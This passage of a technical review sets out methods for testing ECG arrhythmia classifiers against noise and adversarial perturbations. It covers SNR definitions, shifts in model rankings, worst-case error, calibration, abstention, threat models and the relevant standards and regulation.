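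A stricter test would leave one kind of noise out of training. Boulanger left out three noise levels (18, 0 and −6 dB) but used electrode motion artefact throughout, and a new level of familiar noise is easier to handle than a new kind of noise. Developers can also collect noise from their own device using the method in *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings*, which requires only healthy volunteers.

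### Noise that others can reproduce

Lim and colleagues tested twelve conditions. They added compression artefact at 0 or −3 dB, and combined each level with six noise settings: no further noise, each of the three PhysioNet types alone, electrode motion with baseline wander, and all three together, always at 10 dB. The American Heart Association's criteria require a specificity above 99% for normal rhythm and above 95% for most other rhythms that don't need a shock:

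| Compression artefact | Normal rhythm | Other non-shockable rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 99.20–99.43% | 95.48–96.20% |
| −3 dB | 98.43–98.67% | 93.89–94.54% |

The system met both criteria in all six conditions at 0 dB and in none at −3 dB, so a test at only one level would have been misleading. The reported level also depends on how SNR is defined. Lim and colleagues divide the signal's power by the artefact's power, but note that other studies divide it by the combined power of both. If the signal and the artefact have equal power, the SNR is 0 dB by the first formula and −3 dB by the second. The same recordings could therefore be labelled 0 dB, where the system passed, or −3 dB, where it failed.

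An evaluation should also plot performance against noise level separately for each noise type, from nearly clean recordings to the level where performance collapses. Because Lim and colleagues added the PhysioNet noise only at 10 dB, their results don't show how much electrode motion the system can tolerate.

An evaluation should add noise before the filter and have the software find the R peaks itself, so that it tests the whole system, because parts that work separately may not work together. Lim and colleagues replaced the classifier that followed a denoiser with a network trained on more data. The denoiser already made asystole (no heartbeat) look like an organised waveform, and the new network mistook more of these traces for shockable rhythms than the old classifier had.

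### Rankings that change with the disturbance

Which model looks best can depend on the disturbance. *TRACE* reports macro F1 for ten models on clean recordings, with Gaussian noise, with a slow drift, and with two of the twelve leads set to zero. Five of them did as follows on PTB-XL:

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
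| ResNet1D | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| ECGFounder | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HeartLang | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

ResNet1D fell from second of ten models on clean recordings to eighth under drift, while SimCLR, which was pretrained on unlabelled ECGs, rose from last to third. Testing with Gaussian noise alone would have shown almost none of this change in ranking.

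Removing leads is a useful addition to a noise stress test, because noise leaves every heartbeat in place. However, the experimenters chose the two leads at random, and real leads don't fail that way, because they share electrodes. A more realistic test would remove one electrode and recalculate all the leads.

The *TRACE* test applies each disturbance at one strength. It reports only an average over the classes, so it can't show whether drift caused missed diagnoses or false ones.

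### Thresholds, classes and repeated runs

Developers should choose the decision threshold before they see the test results. A device in use usually keeps one threshold, so adjusting it for each noise level can hide the failure that the test should find. *TRACE* set its thresholds on clean validation data and kept them. Lim and colleagues also used one threshold for all twelve conditions. Their first attempt at setting it gave every segment equal weight, so patients with long recordings counted for more. When they averaged the predictions within each recording, as the test did for each patient, the threshold rose from 0.62 to 0.70.

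Results for each class can reveal differences between models that a count of missed shocks alone would not. Lim and colleagues compared their system of three networks with a single wider network of about the same total size. With compression artefact at 0 dB and no other noise, the three networks detected 98.2% of ventricular fibrillation and the wider network detected 97.8%. But in the worst of the six conditions at 0 dB, specificity for normal rhythm was 99.2% for the three networks and 96.8% for the wider network.

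The wider network was also less consistent. Lim and colleagues trained each system on 15 splits of the data. In the worst condition, the wider network's specificity for normal rhythm had a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the three networks. A single training run could have made the wider network look much better or worse than it usually is.

Repeating the noise matters too. For each recording, the tester should draw K different pieces of noise and report two figures:

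mean error = share of all noisy copies that the model gets wrong

worst-case error = share of recordings that the model gets wrong at least once in K draws

Suppose two models each have a mean error of 5%. One always fails on the same 5% of recordings, so its worst-case error is also 5%. The other has an independent 5% chance of failing on any recording in each draw, so its worst-case error over 20 draws is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Taking a second recording would usually correct the second model's mistakes but not the first model's. Adding draws can raise the worst-case error but never lower it, so the figure means little unless the tester states the number of draws, K.

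The uncertainty of the results depends more on the number of patients than on the number of beats. Wang, in *Proposed New Requirements for Testing and Reporting Performance Results*, recommends estimating it with the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. Even with this method, a few patients are rarely enough for a firm conclusion. Lim and colleagues had nine patients with asystole, where the heart association asks for at least 100, so they reported the result without judging whether the system had passed.

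### Two models with the same F1

An invented example shows what an average F1 score can hide. Two models classify 1,000 recordings, 200 of them with atrial fibrillation. The noisy results are averages over several noise types and many draws:

| | Both models, clean | Model A, noisy | Model B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| atrial fibrillation found | 190 | 140 | 190 |
| atrial fibrillation missed | 10 | 60 | 10 |
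| false alarms among the other 800 | 10 | 10 | 85 |
| F1 for atrial fibrillation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Noise might make model A miss 30% of the cases. Model B might still find 95%, but with its false alarm rate rising from about 1% to 11%. In real tests, Bender and colleagues' network mostly missed cases, while the RR-interval classifiers of Li, Liu and colleagues raised false alarms.

Which model is better depends partly on how common atrial fibrillation is. If 10,000 people make noisy recordings, the same error rates give:

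| Share with atrial fibrillation | Missed by A | Missed by B | False alarms from A | False alarms from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 5 | 124 | 1,052 |
| 20% | 600 | 100 | 100 | 850 |

At 1%, model B finds 25 more cases at the price of 928 more false alarms, or 37 for each extra case. At 20%, the price is only 1.5 false alarms for each extra case. In general, if p is the share of people with atrial fibrillation, model B does less harm when

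(cost of a missed case) / (cost of a false alarm) > 0.375 × (1 − p)/p

The 0.375 is B's extra false alarm rate divided by its extra detection rate.

In a clinic for stroke patients, where atrial fibrillation is common and a doctor checks every alarm, model B is probably the better choice. For screening the general public, model A may be better if each alarm leads to a cardiology appointment. If an alarm only leads to a second 30-second recording, 37 alarms may be acceptable to find one more person at risk of a stroke, and model B could be the better choice there too.

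The two models have equal F1 scores only because 20% of the test recordings had atrial fibrillation. If only 1% had it and the error rates stayed the same, model A's F1 would be 0.48 and model B's 0.15. A published F1 score therefore doesn't carry over to a setting where the arrhythmia is rarer.

For a given sensitivity and specificity, a smaller share of alarms is correct when the arrhythmia is rarer. Premature ventricular beats make up 7% of the beats in the MIT-BIH recordings that Wang considers. If a detector had 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, about 93% of the premature ventricular beats it reported in those recordings would be real. Wang calculates that this share would fall to 31% for a patient with ten such beats an hour, and to 4.4% for a patient with one an hour.

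The table does not show whether model B would still find more cases than model A if its threshold were raised enough to remove most of its false alarms. The tester should therefore also compare the models' detection rates at the same false alarm rate, with thresholds chosen on separate validation data.

### False alarms in healthy people who move

A percentage can make false alarms look rarer than they feel to a patient or nurse. Wang notes that a monitor processes about 100,000 beats per patient per day, so a specificity of 99.5% still means about 500 false detections of premature ventricular beats a day. He recommends reporting this daily count alongside the percentage.

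Healthy volunteers offer a direct way to count false alarms, because any arrhythmia that the system reports in a person with a normal rhythm is an error. Boulanger ran the accelerometer system on 20 healthy volunteers during everyday activities, without retraining it, and compared it with a classifier that used only the ECG. The hourly figures below assume 70 beats per minute at rest and 150 while running:

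| Activity | System | Normal beats called abnormal | False labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| rest | ECG only | 2.3% | 97 |
| rest | ECG and accelerometer | 0.9% | 38 |
| running | ECG only | 36.2% | 3,258 |
| running | ECG and accelerometer | 10.4% | 936 |

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.09%, evidently from MIT-BIH. With the accelerometer, the volunteers' rate was ten times as high even at rest and over 100 times as high during running.

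A false label on one beat does not always set off an alarm. Boulanger estimates that requiring five abnormal beats in a row would remove about 90% of false alarms. This estimate is plausible for isolated errors, but running can disturb many beats in a row. A tester should therefore count the alarms that remain after the device applies its alarm rules.

Tests on healthy volunteers also can't show which arrhythmias a system misses. A system that never reported an arrhythmia would raise no false alarms, and one with an accelerometer might learn to ignore everything recorded during movement. A full test would therefore include people who have arrhythmias while they exercise.

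Boulanger tested sensitivity to noise on MIT-BIH, but that database has no accelerometer data, so the program generated a synthetic movement signal from the SNR, with more movement at lower SNRs. At 0 dB, adding this signal raised accuracy from 63.8% to 95.0%. The gain is hard to explain, since the synthetic movement depended on the noise level and not on whether a beat was normal. The result needs to be replicated before it is treated as a benefit of motion sensing.

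### Real recordings and human readers

Simulated noise allows controlled comparisons but leaves out effects such as detached electrodes, so a test also needs recordings that were noisy when collected. The correct label for these recordings may be uncertain. One solution is for patients to wear a second recorder, with electrodes placed where movement disturbs them less, and for cardiologists to determine the label from the cleaner trace.

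Cardiologists should also read the noisy traces given to the network, with the same leads, without seeing the clean versions, and with the option to call a trace unreadable. Suppose the network misclassifies 100 noisy recordings, and most of the cardiologists still diagnose 60 of them correctly. Those 60 errors are evidence of brittleness. For the other 40, the noise may have destroyed the information needed for a diagnosis, and the network should have declined to answer.

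### Calibration and abstention

A network's stated probabilities should remain accurate in noise, because doctors and software use them to decide what needs checking. If a network gives 100 noisy recordings a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation and only 60 of those patients have it, the probabilities are too high by 30 percentage points. Testers usually sort recordings into groups with similar probabilities and average the gaps:

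calibration error = Σ (nᵦ/N) · |oᵦ − pᵦ|

Here N is the total number of recordings, nᵦ is the number in group b, oᵦ is the share of that group with the arrhythmia, and pᵦ is the group's average predicted probability. The tester should calculate this separately at each SNR, since a good overall figure can hide large errors in the noisiest recordings.

*Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* (Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim, 2026) reviewed 79 studies from 2017 to 2025 and found little emphasis on calibration, reproducible evaluation or robustness checks.

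A system that is allowed to give no decision can improve its score by doing so more often. Lim and colleagues cite a commercial defibrillator algorithm that gives no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and its published performance covers only the rest. Their own system gives no decision when two of its networks disagree, which happened for 1.1% to 1.5% of segments at 0 dB. They counted these segments as decisions not to shock, so any that came from a patient who needed a shock counted as errors.

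To test whether the system declined the right segments, Lim and colleagues compared it with four other rules that had to decline equally often. With compression artefact at 0 dB and no other noise, 2.8% of the system's remaining answers were wrong, compared with 2.9% to 3.3% under the other rules. The advantage is small, but it appeared in all twelve conditions.

Counting an undecided result as "no shock" makes sense for a defibrillator, because the device does not shock in that case. In atrial fibrillation screening, counting an undecided result as "no atrial fibrillation" would be dangerous, because quality checks can reject recordings of the arrhythmia itself. The tester should therefore report the share of rejected recordings for each rhythm.

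### Testing against attacks

An attack test should begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and how much they may change the signal. For example, an employee of a dishonest clinic has the ECG file and the network's weights, wants a normal recording classified as atrial fibrillation, and may change each sample by at most 20 µV. Someone outside the clinic might only be able to query the network 1,000 times. A defence that works against the outsider may still fail against the employee, so "robust to attacks" means little unless the threat model is specified.

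The perturbations should look plausible on an ECG, so testing only with ordinary PGD, which produces square waves, is not enough. Cardiologists should diagnose a mix of altered and unaltered traces to confirm that the alterations haven't changed the correct label. It is still uncertain whether the label stays the same for SCAR.

Testing several perturbation sizes shows how accuracy changes with size and helps check the attack. Every perturbation allowed at 10 µV is also allowed at 20 µV, so the network's true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the limit. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing perturbations that cause errors. At a very large limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the recording with another person's.

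Testing a network with one attack is rarely enough to measure its robustness. CASLCNet, for example, looked much safer under PGD than under another attack of the same size. Different attacks can also succeed on different recordings. Suppose one attack fools a network on 300 of 1,000 recordings and another fools it on a different 300. Each test alone gives an accuracy of 70%, but the network withstands both attacks on only 400 recordings. The tester should therefore count a recording as robust only if no attack succeeds on it.

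The attacker should also know about every filter, denoiser, quality gate and random step in the system. Shao and colleagues found that distillation alone lost most of its benefit when the attack targeted the distilled network itself.

Reporting each perturbation's SNR, as well as its largest change in microvolts, would put attacks and noise on the same scale. A tester could then compare three perturbations at the same SNR, on the same network and recordings: random muscle artefact, the most harmful of 180 noise segments, and a smooth adversarial perturbation.

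### What current benchmarks leave out

The main benchmarks for ECG foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks) do not test added noise or attacks. One of these benchmarks, BenchECG by Lunelli and colleagues, does test some models on patients from countries outside the training data. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares four families of foundation models on data from three continents. It measures F1 scores and studies how each model organises ECGs internally, but it does not test noise or attacks either.

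Benchmarks should also test models on noisy ECGs, because clean tests now barely separate some of them. After training on PTB-XL, the foundation models in BenchECG had AUCs between 0.923 and 0.931. A disturbance can separate models much more clearly, as drift did with ECGFounder and HeartLang in the *TRACE* test. Adding recorded noise to the existing benchmark datasets would take little work, since the ECGs, labels and noise records are already public.

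### Standards and regulation

The American standard for testing arrhythmia algorithms is EC57, *Testing and reporting performance results* (2012), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The 2012 edition, reaffirmed in 2020, is still the latest. It sets out a reproducible test and emphasises results for each recording, so many errors in one patient are less likely to be lost in an average.

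EC57 does include a noise test. PhysioNet's guide to the standard lists the Noise Stress Test Database, which has twelve recordings, among the five required databases. But these recordings add electrode motion noise to only two MIT-BIH records, so the test can't show how a network handles muscle artefact alone, or noise in other people's ECGs. Many ECG networks are trained on MIT-BIH, and PhysioNet warns against predicting real-world performance from the five databases, especially if the developer used them to build the algorithm.

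The international standard for portable ECG monitors, IEC 60601-2-47 (International Electrotechnical Commission, *Medical electrical equipment*, 2012), sets minimum performance requirements for monitors that analyse the ECG automatically. MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-47 (AAMI/ANSI EC 57) Databases* lists the same noise database for this standard. The standard excludes devices that don't record and analyse continuously, so it seems to leave out a handheld recorder that someone uses for 30 seconds.

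A successor, IEC 80601-2-86, will cover more devices. The 2026 draft, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), includes watches and patches that record an ECG for diagnosis or monitoring, but not fitness trackers. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new standard will absorb EC57 and base its tests on what an algorithm is for as well as the type of device that runs it. That account dates from an early draft, when the committee had found no new databases suitable for a standard. More devices may therefore have to pass a noise test that is not much better than the current one.

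Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of disturbance in general terms. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The act set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists model evasion, which includes adversarial examples, as a security threat. Neither text sets an SNR, a type of noise or a perturbation size, so developers have to choose their own tests.

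### Common noise first or worst case first

Some people would test common noise first because it occurs so often. Everyone who wears a monitor moves, but nobody has shown that attackers are altering ECGs in practice, and someone committing fraud usually has easier methods. Noise tests can also lead to ordinary improvements, such as better electrodes or asking the patient to sit still and repeat the recording.

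One reason to test the worst case first is that an average can't rule out a rare failure that someone could cause on purpose in a patient they choose. An attack on stored recordings also needs no volunteers, so a developer can run one early, while the network is still easy to change. Starting with attacks may also lead the developer to use adversarial training, which is more likely to help with noise than noise augmentation is to help with attacks.

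Developers of a watch or a bedside monitor should first measure missed arrhythmias and false alarms in people who move, because noise is more common than attacks in these settings. Passing an attack test would not make up for a bad result. A network that approves insurance claims from ECG files that clinics submit should be tested against attacks first, because the clinic has both the file and a reason to alter it, and the insurer can ask for a new recording if the first one is noisy.
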